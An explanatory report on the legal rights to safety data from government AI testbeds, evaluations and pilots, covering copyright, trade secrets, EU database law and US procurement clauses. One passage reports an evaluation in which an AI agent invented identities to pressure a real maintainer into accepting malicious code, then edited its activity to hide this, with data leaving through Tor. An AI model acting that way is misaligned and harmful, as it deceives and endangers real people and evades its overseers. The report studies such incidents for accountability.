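# Who owns safety data from publicly funded AI testbeds and pilots

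## What data do public AI tests produce, and what can anyone own in it?

Governments fund tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, run their own, and try the systems out in public services. The British and American governments each announced a dedicated body for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, and older public laboratories have added AI programmes. The tests produce questions, replies, full session transcripts, scores, and accounts of what went wrong. Safety data is the part of this material that shows how a system fails or could cause harm. Developers want it so they can fix their products, and sometimes so they can keep the failures quiet. Agencies want it to decide what to buy or restrict, and safety researchers want it because they can rarely produce such data themselves.

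US and EU law recognise very little in test data that anyone could own, which is the main reason the usual question in these disputes, who owns the data, has no good answer. Both bodies of law do recognise narrower rights, and who holds them depends on the kind of data and on whose machines the test ran.

### Three settings

A testbed is a publicly funded facility or programme that tests AI systems under set conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, built one called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes its first round, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications were chatbots meant to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip. ARIA tested them with scripted prompts, people trying to break the guardrails, and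 ordinary users. NIST chose the tasks as harmless stand-ins, with a plot spoiler, for instance, representing private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

In a government evaluation, a public body examines a developer's model, often in a configuration unavailable to the public. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents, which are systems that work through many steps unaided. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some agents targeted real people and organisations. The institute has access to models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to the news site Country News, so a developer unhappy with how it handles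 the data could presumably stop cooperating.

A pilot is a time-limited trial of an AI system in real public-service use, usually one that the agency buys or hosts. Suppose a city housing office pays for a chatbot to answer tenants' questions for six months, and the supplier runs it on its own servers. The data are a by-product of the service, since nobody designed the pilot as an experiment. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) observes that many organisations using AI record real outcomes and user feedback, but seldom release them for research or collect them under research protocols. That is a pity, because a pilot is the only one of these settings in which the system's users have a real problem to solve.

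### The layers of data

Each of these tests produces several kinds of data, made by different people and useful to them for different reasons.

| Layer | Who creates it | Who usually holds it | Developer's use | Agency's use | Rival's use | Safety researcher's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Agency or an outside data provider | Agency | Prepare for the test, or train on it | Test the next model | Prepare for the same test | Check what the test measures |
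| Model outputs | Developer's system, answering a tester | Developer and agency | Correct bad replies | Compare products | Train a competing model | Study the failures |
| Evaluation logs | System and tester together | Whoever runs the test machinery | Trace the cause of a failure | Investigate, and audit its own test | Learn how the product works | Look for behaviour the testers missed |
| Human judgements | Annotators and test users | Agency or its contractor | Contest a verdict | Turn transcripts into scores | Tune a product to the judges | Measure how far judges disagree |
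| Scores | Agency | Agency, then everyone if it publishes | Advertise or dispute them | Decide what to buy or restrict | See where it stands | Track trends |
| Incident reports | Agency, developer or both | Whoever wrote them | Repair the fault, limit liability | Change controls, warn others | Check its own product | Find causes and patterns |
| Operating records (usage, faults, complaints, network traffic) | The running service and its staff | Supplier or agency | Improve and bill for the product | Judge value, spot trouble | Estimate the customer's needs | Compare test results with real use |
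| Personal data | Users, testers and people they mention | Whoever holds the logs | Personalise, or train | Deliver the service | Find customers | Learn who bears the harm |

Test questions become less useful once developers can see them. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, a high score may reflect only that the questions were in the training data, a problem that Schwartz and colleagues call data contamination. NIST published the scripted prompts for ARIA in full, but it wants to keep the questions secret in a newer testbed. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a scheme in which an outside data provider contributes a task and a dataset that nobody else can see, and receives careful measurements of leading models in return. This is a held-out test, which keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. In its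 *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST undertakes to protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal label for sensitive but unclassified material. The data provider is separate from both the developer and NIST, and has its own reasons to care who sees the data.

Model outputs are only the system's replies. Evaluation logs also include the inputs and any actions the system took, and more than one party may hold a copy. Under NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement*, the chatbot runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a web interface that NIST or a contractor operates. The interface records every exchange, and the developer may record it too. The contractor receives the raw data first and removes personal details before passing it on, so for a while three organisations can hold overlapping versions of the same conversation.

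The July 2026 evaluation shows why researchers press for logs in particular. An agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A pass-or-fail result would have recorded none of this. UK AISI's staff reconstructed these events from the run transcripts, using automated scanning followed by expert review. The logs are also relevant to when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, which the institute has left open.

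Test scores depend on how people judge the transcripts, more than an outsider might guess. NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 ARIA dialogues. On whether a chatbot had broken a guardrail, the uncalibrated answers were 185 yes, 445 no and 334 in various undetermined categories. The calibrated answers were 49 yes and 218 no. The share of violations among definite answers therefore drops from 29% to 18%. Anyone who received only the calibrated figure could not investigate why it differs from the uncalibrated one.

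Scores reduce the data further. ARIA's index runs to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. The meal-planning chatbot that NIST uses as an example got 6.30 in scripted testing, 3.39 against people trying to break it, and 2.80 with ordinary users. Its overall score is 6.30, and in all three published examples the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. That choice is defensible, but a housing office that saw only the 6.30 would not learn that the chatbot had the least trouble with ordinary users. Readers need item-level results, meaning the result for each question or session, to see what produced a summary score like this. NIST also decides whether scores are published with identifying names. ARIA participants may anonymise their submissions, while AITE's leaderboard identifies each model.

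The same compression affects evaluations of the most capable models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. A rival can use that result without further detail, but a researcher or a criminal would want the attack paths, which the institute had not deliberately planted.

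An incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (8%). Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of roughly one in five for that model. The institute warns against reading much into small numbers under unusual conditions, and some task prompts were misconfigured. Readers can calculate these rates only because the institute published the number of runs per model alongside the incidents.

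An operating record first exposed the incident. General security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the team read the agent's transcripts only after that. Agreements about "evaluation data" can easily leave out such records, because people rarely think of network traffic as a test result. In a pilot, the equivalents are records of complaints, outages, and times when staff overruled the system, and these may be more useful for safety than the transcripts.

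Personal data appear throughout the other layers. ARIA's testers volunteered, but the housing office's tenants would type in their rent arrears, illnesses and children's names because they needed an answer. The maintainer whom UK AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to anything, yet presumably appears in a government log.

### Why ownership is the wrong unit

The leading American authority on owning facts is *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had refused to license its listings to Feist, a publisher of regional directories, and Feist copied them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Court ruled for Feist because copyright rewards originality, and a person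 who finds a fact has not created it. A compiler can hold copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but this protection is "thin", so others may take the facts and arrange them differently.

The Court also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which the labour of collecting facts earned a right in them. An AI evaluation may cost a great deal in computing and expert time, but that expense doesn't give the agency or the developer ownership of the findings. If a test shows that a model attacked real people in a fifth of its runs, that result is a fact, and anyone who lawfully learns it may repeat it.

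Copyright covers some of the text, including prompts, questionnaires and the narrative of an incident report. A held-out test may also qualify as an original selection of questions. But works by US federal employees carry no copyright inside the United States. The status of model outputs is less clear. *Feist* ties copyright to an author's independent creation, though the case did not concern machines. ARIA's terms require software to generate every reply, with no human input from the developer's side, which leaves the developer little basis for claiming authorship.

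Trade secret law protects facts that copyright cannot, but on stricter conditions. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), business, scientific or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because people who could profit from disclosing or using it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, lists actual secrecy as a separate, third requirement. Publication ends the protection. A rival's own lawful discovery also ends it, at least against that rival, because the statute excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means".

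A held-out test clearly fits the definition of a trade secret because its value depends on secrecy. A developer's claim that its own model's failures are a trade secret is harder to assess. The statute covers every kind of technical information, and a competitor could use the failures in a sales pitch or to avoid an expensive mistake. But information doesn't have economic value as a secret just because its release would be embarrassing, and anyone can look for failures in a chatbot on a public website. The claim looks strongest where the government tested an unreleased model, or one with its filters off, because no outsider could lawfully repeat the test. Even then, the statute defines the owner as whoever rightfully holds title to the secret or a licence in it, which doesn't settle who owns a log produced by running an agency's test on a developer's model.

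European law adds a right that the US lacks. Since 1996 an EU directive has let anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it, for 15 years. This right is the closest thing to ownership of data as such, but it suits test data badly. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, a 2004 case about horse-racing lists, the EU's Court of Justice counted money spent on gathering existing material but not money spent on creating new material. Test results look like created material. An agency could argue that it invested in verifying or presenting them, and it might win on a large annotated collection.

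The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, narrowed the right again. Its Article 43, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 43 Data Act*, removes database protection from data generated by a "connected product" or "related service". Nexus Security's *Looking at Article 43 of the EU Data Act* describes a connected product as a device that collects and can transmit data about its use or surroundings, and whose main function is not storing, processing or transmitting data. A related service is software that the product needs to work properly. A driverless shuttle in a city testbed would qualify, but the housing office's chatbot probably would not, since it belongs to no device. The recital to Article 43 also mentions "other machine-generated data", and a lawyer might argue that this covers chatbot logs, but in EU law a recital can only help interpret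 an article, not extend it. The text may also change. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) tracks amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

Article 43 is unlikely to help researchers much in any case, because losing the database right does not oblige a company to share its data. As the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2024) points out, the company can still restrict access by contract or with a password.

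Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), tenants can ask for a copy of what the chatbot recorded about them and, in some circumstances, have it corrected or erased, whoever holds the file. They cannot use these rights to claim the transcript as property or to demand that the city publish it. The scope of the rights is also uncertain. *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing* (Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim, 2022) notes that the law applies only if someone might identify the person, and that techniques for re-identifying people in anonymised data keep improving. The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Whether privacy justifies withholding test data is a separate question from who holds rights in the data.

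Tiedrich and colleagues also observe that it is often unclear whether commentators who speak of "data ownership" in non-personal data mean anything beyond factual control, unless a trade secret or other intellectual property right applies. That seems about right for AI test data. A party that has the only copy, controls access to it and has good legal advice can act much like an owner without holding any property right.

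### Seven rights in place of one

Asking who may do what with the data is more useful than asking who owns them. Seven rights cover most disputes: to hold the data, use them, train on them, disclose them, publish them, delete them, and veto what others do with them. Disclosing means passing data to chosen recipients, as UK AISI did when it told the software platform GitHub what the agents had done there. Publishing means making them available to everyone. Training is listed separately from use because it can permanently spoil a test, and because people who would let a developer study a transcript may object to the developer using it to build its next product.

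The table shows roughly who has each right if the contract doesn't specify. Its entries are inferences from the general rules above. Funding and procurement law can override these defaults, and US federal contracts come with standard categories of data rights.

| Right | Test on the agency's machines | Pilot on the supplier's servers | What limits the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (keep a copy) | Agency, and the developer for whatever its own servers record | Supplier; the agency has only what the product shows or exports | Data protection law, for personal data |
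| Use (analyse for one's own ends) | Each party that holds a copy | Supplier | Duties of confidence; in the EU and UK, a supplier acting for an agency must follow its instructions on personal data |
| Train on | Each party that holds a copy | Supplier | The same, plus any copyright in the test items |
| Disclose (pass to chosen recipients) | Agency, unless it received the data in confidence | Supplier | Trade secret and data protection law |
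| Publish (open to everyone) | Agency, for facts and its own text | Supplier; the agency may report what it has learned for itself | Copyright, trade secret and data protection law |
| Delete | Each party, for its own copy | Supplier, for its own copy | Public-records law; people's right to erasure |
| Veto (stop another party) | Nobody outright; a developer can claim a trade secret or refuse future access | Nobody outright; the supplier can decline to hand data over | Courts, and the agency's bargaining power |

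Almost everything in the table follows from the first row, because a party without a copy of the data cannot analyse, publish or delete the data, even if the law would allow this. The law seldom requires a party that has a copy to share it.

The ARIA agreement changes these defaults substantially with a few written terms. It uses the word "title" only for patents and other rights in inventions by NIST's employees. For the data, it grants specific permissions. NIST must delete the developer's software and access credentials within 60 days of the project's end, apart from one copy it may keep to show compliance. NIST may publish the anonymised logs and judgements. The developer may release its own chatbot's replies but no other part of the logs. It can leave on 30 days' notice, but leaving does not affect replies that NIST has already collected, so the developer cannot block a bad result by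 withdrawing afterwards. The agreement has no clause on training, and once NIST publishes a log, anyone may train a model on it.

The housing office has no such terms. In Europe it could still insist that the supplier return or delete the tenants' personal data after the six months, because data protection law requires this of a supplier acting on an agency's behalf. But it would have to ask the supplier for the fault records, the filter settings and the list of questions the chatbot got wrong.

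## What rights does the public get when it pays?

The city housing office has to negotiate for its fault records because US federal procurement rules do not cover cities. A federal agency running the same pilot starts from a stronger position because the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, has standard data clauses, and the main one favors the public. But the clause that applies depends on how the agency spends the money. The agency could publish a set of failure logs immediately under one kind of agreement, but might be unable to show them to an independent researcher for 20 years under another.

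The government is also rewriting these rules. It first posted new text for each part of the FAR, and agencies adopted that text through "class deviations", or standing permissions to depart from the official version. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with proposals covering 20 parts, and OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced that two more packages would follow. Contracts under the old, interim and final texts will therefore run side by side for some years. This matters less for test data because the interim text of Part 27, which covers patents, data and copyright, keeps the main data clause and the old categories of rights.

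The table shows the position for data that a test or pilot newly creates, if nobody negotiates anything different.

| Funding route | What the agency may do with the new data | When restrictions end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civilian contract | Anything, including publish | There are none |
| Defence contract | Anything, if the contract specified the test; otherwise it depends on who paid | Usually after five years for mixed funding; never for purely private funding |
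| Small-business research award (defence version) | Use them mostly inside government | After 20 years, and then only for government purposes |
| Commercial purchase | Whatever the vendor's licence allows | Whenever the licence provides |
| CRADA with a federal laboratory | Use them, but keep them confidential if the parties so agree | After five years at most |

### Ordinary contracts

The standard civilian clause is *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014). It gives the government unlimited rights in data first produced in performing the contract, and in most other data the contractor delivers. Unlimited rights allow the government to use and disclose the data for any purpose and to let others do the same. If an agency pays a firm to test a chatbot and the firm delivers 500 transcripts, the agency can post them online, subject to privacy law, even if they show the chatbot performing badly.

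The contractor may also use, release or publish any of this data that it first produced, unless the law or an express term of the contract forbids it. By default, this includes training its next model on the transcripts.

The government has only limited rights in data that contain trade secrets or confidential business information and that concern something a firm developed at its own expense. A vendor's internal safety tests from before the contract would usually qualify. The vendor can withhold such data if it identifies what it is withholding and supplies "form, fit, and function data" instead. For software, that means a description of what the program does and how well it has to perform, which doesn't explain how it failed.

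Under the civilian clause, a vendor probably cannot withhold new failure logs by arguing that they describe a model it built with its own money. The right to withhold does not cover data first produced under the contract, and the only exception is for minor modifications to data that already had limited rights.

An agency that wants a vendor's earlier safety tests can require their delivery by using Alternate II, an optional version of the clause. It may then list the purposes for which people outside government can see the test data. *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text of Part 27, gives evaluation by outsiders as one example. If the agency lists no purposes, it needs the vendor's permission to show the data to anyone outside government, including independent researchers.

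The public's rights also depend on how the vendor marks its data. Data that arrive without a restrictive marking count as unlimited rights data, and a vendor that forgot the marking normally has six months to ask for a correction. An agency that doubts a marking has to write to the vendor and allow 60 days for a justification. If it then rules against the vendor, the vendor has 90 days to sue, and the agency must respect the marking until the case ends. A vendor that marks everything therefore gains at least some delay, even where its claim is weak.

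The rules for universities differ from those for companies. Agencies may not restrict a university's reporting of results from unclassified basic or applied research done under contract, except where a statute allows it. An agency that hires a university to study a chatbot's failures would therefore struggle to keep the right to block the paper.

### The delivered-data trap

The rights in the standard clause can be of little use in practice. *FAR Overhaul* explains that data rights clauses set out what each side may do with data, but not which data the contractor must deliver. The contract must specify that separately. Otherwise, an agency can have unlimited rights in session logs that it never receives.

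Suppose a federal housing agency buys a chatbot pilot, and the contract calls for monthly usage figures and a final report. During the pilot, the chatbot gives tenants wrong advice about eviction. The vendor's engineers use the logs to find the cause, and the final report mentions "isolated accuracy issues". The vendor first produced those logs under the contract, so in principle the agency could publish them. But the list of deliverables doesn't require the vendor to send them, and unless the contract requires the vendor to keep them, it can delete them on its usual schedule.

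Another gap is that the definition of data excludes information "incidental to contract administration", including management information. A vendor could try to put outage reports and complaint counts in that category.

Two provisions in the FAR would help if the contracting officer includes them. The first, clause 52.227-16, lets an agency order any data that the contractor first produced or specifically used in the work, at any time during the contract and for three years after accepting the last deliverable. The agency pays for conversion and delivery, and the contractor must keep the data for that period unless the agency releases it from that duty. Officers normally include this clause in contracts for experimental, research or demonstration work. A pilot can reasonably be called a demonstration, but an officer who buys it as an ordinary software subscription may never consider the clause.

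The other provision, Alternate V of the standard clause, gives the agency three years to inspect withheld data at the contractor's premises, either to check a claim of limited rights or to evaluate the work. People from outside government can inspect the data for the agency. An evaluator could therefore read the data but not take a copy. The provision applies only to data that the contractor withheld as private, so it would not cover logs that the contract failed to mention.

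Contractors' lawyers know that the government can have the right to use a dataset without being able to obtain it. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) advises contractors to look for data-ordering clauses and broad lists of deliverables, which they may be able to modify to keep such a dataset out of the government's reach. It also suggests offering AI models only in static, offline form, or making clear that any updates to a dataset happen outside the contract. Placing updates outside the contract goes further than non-delivery, because data produced there never become "first produced" data. These steps are sensible for a firm protecting a valuable training set, but a firm could also use them to keep its failures private.

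### Defence contracts and small firms

The Defense Department's (DoD's) own supplement to the FAR also has new text. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026) took effect on 1 February 2026. For noncommercial products, it requires contracting officers to use clause 252.227-7989, which appears to replace the 252.227-7013 of older contracts.

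Under the defence rules, the government's rights in technical data about a system generally depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it has unlimited rights. If the firm paid for everything, the government has limited rights with no end date, and can share the data with outsiders only in a few cases, such as for emergency repairs, with support contractors, or for evaluation by a foreign government. These exceptions do not cover independent researchers. If both paid, the government gets "government purpose rights", which let it use the data freely inside government and share them outside for government work, but not for commercial use. These rights normally become unlimited five years after the contract is signed, though the parties can negotiate a different period.

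The government has unlimited rights in studies, analyses and test data produced under a contract that specified the study or test as part of the work, even if the firm paid for the system itself. Suppose a company builds a drone-navigation model with its own money. If DoD's contract calls for 200 test flights, the government gets unlimited rights in the results. If the company instead notices faults while supplying the drones, and the statement of work specified no test, the government is more likely to get only limited rights in its record of those faults. Classification and export controls may still keep the results from the public.

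The delivered-data trap exists here too, and DoD's stated policy may even encourage it. Officers are to acquire only the data and rights the agency needs and, where practicable, to have contractors price each data deliverable separately. That is reasonable for drawings of an aircraft part but awkward for failure logs, because no one knows which logs they will need until something has gone wrong. DoD does have some means of enforcing a clear demand for logs, though, because it can withhold up to 10% of the contract price if technical data arrive in an unacceptable state.

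Some AI logs might fall outside the defence rules. Evans and Conroy point out that DoD's standard rights cover software and technical data, and that a dataset may be neither, giving the example of a database of benefit claims and how officials resolved them. Conversations between soldiers and a chatbot about housing allowances would raise the same problem. DoD would then have to negotiate for rights that a civilian agency gets by default.

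Small firms get much stronger protection. Two federal programmes, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer, fund their early work, including work on AI. Under DoD's rules, the government has only limited rights in most technical data from these awards, and similarly narrow rights in the software, for 20 years after the award date. Failure data from an award signed in December 2026 could therefore stay restricted until December 2046. After the 20 years, the government gets permanent government purpose rights, which still do not let it release the data for everyone's use. The protection also covers later contracts that extend the original work, even if another programme funds them.

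An agency cannot avoid this by making openness a condition of the award, because the two sides may negotiate different terms only after the award, and only if both agree. The clause lists some categories of data in which the government has unlimited rights from the start, so an agency should check that list before assuming everything is closed. Civilian awards also need checking, because *FAR Overhaul* prescribes a separate clause for them, 52.227-20, and still cites a Small Business Administration directive from 2002, while the defence text cites one from 2023.

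The case for protecting small firms is that a large competitor could otherwise get their inventions through the government. That is a good reason to protect a design, but it seems a weaker reason to restrict a record of how the finished system misled the public. The rules make no general distinction between designs and such records.

### Commercial licences and CRADAs

Many AI pilots will not use any of these clauses, because the agency is buying a product the vendor already sells. The FAR directs agencies to acquire commercial software under the vendor's customary public licence, so long as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The standard data clause is optional for such purchases. The contract must still address the government's rights to use, disclose, modify, distribute and reproduce the software, but it could do so without mentioning logs.

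The agency can ask for more than the default rights. *FAR Overhaul* warns officers that vendors' standard terms may not suit a government contract, and it gives the contract's own terms precedence where the two conflict. An agency that wants failure records from a commercial chatbot can therefore get them if the vendor agrees, but the default rights don't include them.

The government may keep some rights in session logs even under a restrictive licence. The FAR treats databases as data, not software, and Evans and Conroy think that a civilian agency's minimum rights in a database would generally survive a commercial licence. A collection of session logs looks more like a database than a program. But the argument is strongest where the contract includes the standard data clause alongside the licence, and the agency would still have to obtain the logs.

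Under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or knowledge, but the laboratory gives the partner no money. NIST's AI consortium uses one. The governing statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), indefinitely bars the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that it obtained from the partner. The laboratory may also agree to keep results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential information had the partner supplied them.

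Five years is a maximum, and the statute does not require the laboratory to grant any protection to joint results. A laboratory could agree to protect failure logs for six months, or not at all. It would also have to be careful about who runs the test, because if the partner tests its own model beforehand and brings the results, they count as the partner's confidential information and the five-year limit does not apply.

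### The Genesis Mission template

The most detailed federal terms on AI data in this area come from the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to speed up research with AI, led by the Department of Energy and the White House science office. On 31 March 2026 the department posted its sample contracts, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). Other transaction agreements fall outside ordinary procurement and grant rules, so their terms are negotiable. The samples are meant for building scientific models, not for safety testing, but they explicitly cover prompts, outputs and evaluations, which the FAR's data clause does not mention.

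Its central term is the "AI Artifact". The definition covers the following if the project created, used or improved them: datasets, code, models and their weights, prompts, outputs, documentation, metadata, test and evaluation suites, synthetic data, and the summary documents known as model cards. Evaluation logs are not listed by name, but they consist mostly of prompts, outputs and metadata, so the definition very probably covers them.

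The wide definition has limited benefit for the public because the template uses it mainly to divide rights between the collaborating company and laboratory. The government's own rights attach to "delivered Data", as in the FAR, so even a contract written specifically for AI still has the delivered-data trap.

Each award uses one of two appendices on data rights. Under the Open appendix, the government has unlimited rights in all delivered data. It can ignore any restrictive marking after giving the company at least 30 days to resubmit the data with the correct marking. The company may claim copyright, but the government gets a permanent licence to copy and distribute the material. These terms do not require anyone to publish. A later version for national laboratories, Fermilab's *Clause H.46* (2026), adds that the department encourages recipients of open awards to make their results public.

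The Proprietary appendix lets the company mark new data as protected. This covers data the team prepares for training and any data generated while creating the model, which would include most test logs. The government and its contractors can still use protected data, but they may not publish them or share them with anyone else for a set number of years after the data were first produced. After that, the government has unlimited rights.

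The March appendix leaves the number of years blank. Its paragraph granting the government unlimited rights in unprotected data also mistakenly refers to the notice for the company's older private data instead of the notice for new protected data. Fermilab's July version corrects the reference and sets the usual maximum at five years, citing the CRADA statute.

#### What a company cannot mark as protected

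Under the template, a company may not mark as protected a summary report, research data that appear in the project's publications, or general data showing progress towards the department's technical targets. It also may not protect "general test or performance results demonstrating technical breakthroughs, milestones or achievements".

That last item covers successes. A result showing that the model met its accuracy target has to stay unprotected, but the company could probably mark a log of the model recommending a dangerous procedure as protected, because the log demonstrates no breakthrough or achievement. An overall failure rate might count as general data on progress if the department had set a target for failures. The template lists robustness against adversarial attacks as a possible requirement for a finished model, and an officer who writes it into an award would strengthen the case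 for open results. Otherwise, the public may be unable to see where the model failed, even if it learns that the model passed.

The summary report is the public's best remaining chance of getting safety data, because the company cannot protect it. But the template does not say what the report must contain, so an officer who wants it to include the number and types of failures needs to ask for them.

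#### What outside researchers can see

The template does let the government give non-profit research institutions a company's limited rights data, which the company developed at its own expense before or outside the project. The institutions may use the data only for evaluation and may not pass them on. Surprisingly, the template has no equivalent provision for the new protected data, which the public helped to pay for. The government can show those data to outsiders in confidence, but only to evaluate work under the agreement.

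A non-profit could therefore receive protected logs as a reviewer of the project, but it would need the company's written permission to receive them for a wider study comparing failures across ten projects. If the government had the company's older private tests, it could let the same non-profit evaluate them. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of safety or fairness to the taxpayer, and may exist only because the two notices came from different older contracts.

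The Proprietary appendix also limits sharing abroad. For two years after the agreement ends, the company needs the department's approval to give non-public data to bodies owned or controlled by a foreign government, which would include the UK AI Security Institute. For countries of concern, such as China and Russia, the restriction has no end date. The template exempts a free licence to the general public, so a company could publish its failure logs, if it had the right to, but would need approval to share them privately with the institute.

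#### The data use agreement

A third document, the data use agreement, governs dealings between the company and the national laboratory. This template does set a protection period, allowing the party that generates an AI artifact to mark it as protected for five years. Each party owns the artifacts it develops alone, and the two jointly own those they develop together. Because property law recognises few rights in test results, "own" here mostly describes what the parties promise each other.

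Several of its terms would be useful in a safety pilot:

| Subject | What the agreement requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Both parties keep enough to reproduce results and support safety audits | How long to keep them, and who may conduct an audit |
| Tests of bias, robustness and security | The parties use agreed test suites and supply results on reasonable request | Whether anyone outside the project can make such a request |
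| Benchmark results | The parties may publish after both have reviewed them | Whether a party can block publication after its review |
| Security incidents | Each party promptly tells the other | Any duty to tell the public or other users |
| Released models | A model card lists known risks and evaluation metrics | How much detail to include |

The duty to keep logs addresses the risk that a company deletes the evidence, but it does not by itself give the government a copy. For benchmark results, a companion document called the Bridge Agreement appears to let the other party review publication but not veto it. That party has 30 days to send written objections, which the publishing party must consider. A company that wanted a veto would be better off marking the results as protected.

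The funding agreement also requires the company to provide any information or documents about the work that the department or federal auditors request, which is broad enough to cover an undelivered log on a company server. It is unclear whether a file sent to an auditor then becomes "delivered Data", with the rights that follow. The lawyers Evans and Conroy warn defence contractors that audits can lead to delivery in unexpected ways.

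### The same failure logs under both sets of terms

Suppose a company and a national laboratory adapt a language model to plan chemistry experiments. In January 2027 the company runs 1,000 tests, and in 40 of them the model proposes an unsafe step. The award requires the company to deliver the logs. Under Proprietary terms, the company marks the logs of all 40 unsafe tests as protected for five years.

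| Time | Open terms | Proprietary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 (January 2027) | The department may publish the logs or give them to any researcher | The department and its contractors may use the logs; an outside reviewer may see them in confidence to evaluate the project |
| Year 3 (January 2030) | Same as year 0 | Same as year 0, unless the logs have become public or the company has released them without confidentiality |
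| Year 6 (January 2033) | Same as year 0 | Protection ended in January 2032, and the department may publish the logs |

This assumes that export controls, privacy law and safety concerns do not prevent publication. Some of the 40 logs might contain instructions that nobody should publish, whichever appendix the award uses.

Both sets of terms eventually give the public the same rights, but they are very different for research because AI changes so quickly. Logs that were five years old in December 2026 would describe systems from before the release of ChatGPT. They would interest historians and perhaps people studying long-term trends, but they would be little use for fixing or regulating a current model. In years 0 to 5, a researcher outside the project might know that the model failed in 4% of 1,000 tests, if the summary report gave the figure, but could not check whether those 40 failures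 had a common cause.

If the award had not required delivery, the department would have no logs of its own to publish in year 6 under either appendix. It would depend on the company still existing and having kept unused files for five years.

The department could set a shorter period for failures alone, because other transaction agreements are negotiable and the Proprietary appendix leaves the term for the department to fill in. An officer could write five years for the model's training data and six months for records of unsafe behaviour, which would give the company time to repair the fault. Nothing in the template suggests that the department has considered this.

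### Training on government data

Purchasing rules have dealt more with what vendors do with the government's data than with what the public can learn from vendors' data. The standard FAR clause lets a contractor reuse the data it produces, but Evans and Conroy wrote in 2024 that agencies were increasingly restricting such reuse for AI.

In April 2025, the budget office made the restriction general. In memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI, it told agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency inputs, and the resulting outputs, to train public or commercial AI models without the agency's explicit consent. It also asked agencies to settle rights in data and intellectual property in each contract, so the details are decided purchase by purchase.

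In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, published a draft clause that went further. Under it, the government would own the data its staff put into an AI system and the outputs they got back, and vendors could not train on either. The clause applies to a pilot only if the pilot's contract includes it.

These restrictions protect tenants who type private details into a chatbot, but they can also make it harder to correct unsafe advice. A vendor may want to train its commercial model on transcripts where the model gave wrong eviction advice, so that it stops making those errors. Under M-25-22, the vendor needs the agency's explicit consent, which the agency won't have given if it never considered the question. A ban on training also doesn't help outside researchers, because it limits the vendor's use of the logs without giving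 anyone else a copy.

The EU's voluntary model clauses for public purchases of AI let the public body keep the rights to its own datasets and restrict how the supplier uses them. The version for high-risk systems also requires the system to record events automatically, so the logs should at least exist. The British government's Model Services Contract, a general template for large service contracts, lets the supplier use government data only to perform the contract. Government data includes data that the contract requires the supplier to generate, which would cover a chatbot's failure log if the contract required one. If it didn't, the supplier could argue that it owned the log, much as it could in the United States.

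## What do the published agreements for government AI testbeds say?

Procurement clauses matter less when a public body runs its own testbed, because it can write the terms itself. NIST did this for ARIA, its chatbot testbed, and put the full agreement online. ARIA has completed a pilot round, so anyone can compare what the agreement allowed with what NIST later published.

### How ARIA divides the data

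NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* classifies the material a developer supplies as proprietary or non-proprietary before testing starts. Access credentials and the software that connects the chatbot to NIST's test interface are proprietary, while the chatbot's replies to testers are non-proprietary. A developer that has signed the agreement would therefore struggle to claim later that a reply was a trade secret.

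Developers give up fairly little under this arrangement, because the model stays on their servers and NIST never receives its weights. A rival would want the weights far more than a transcript about meal planning.

| Material | What NIST may do | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and connecting software | Use them for the project, then delete them within 60 days of its end, apart from one copy to show compliance | Use and share them freely |
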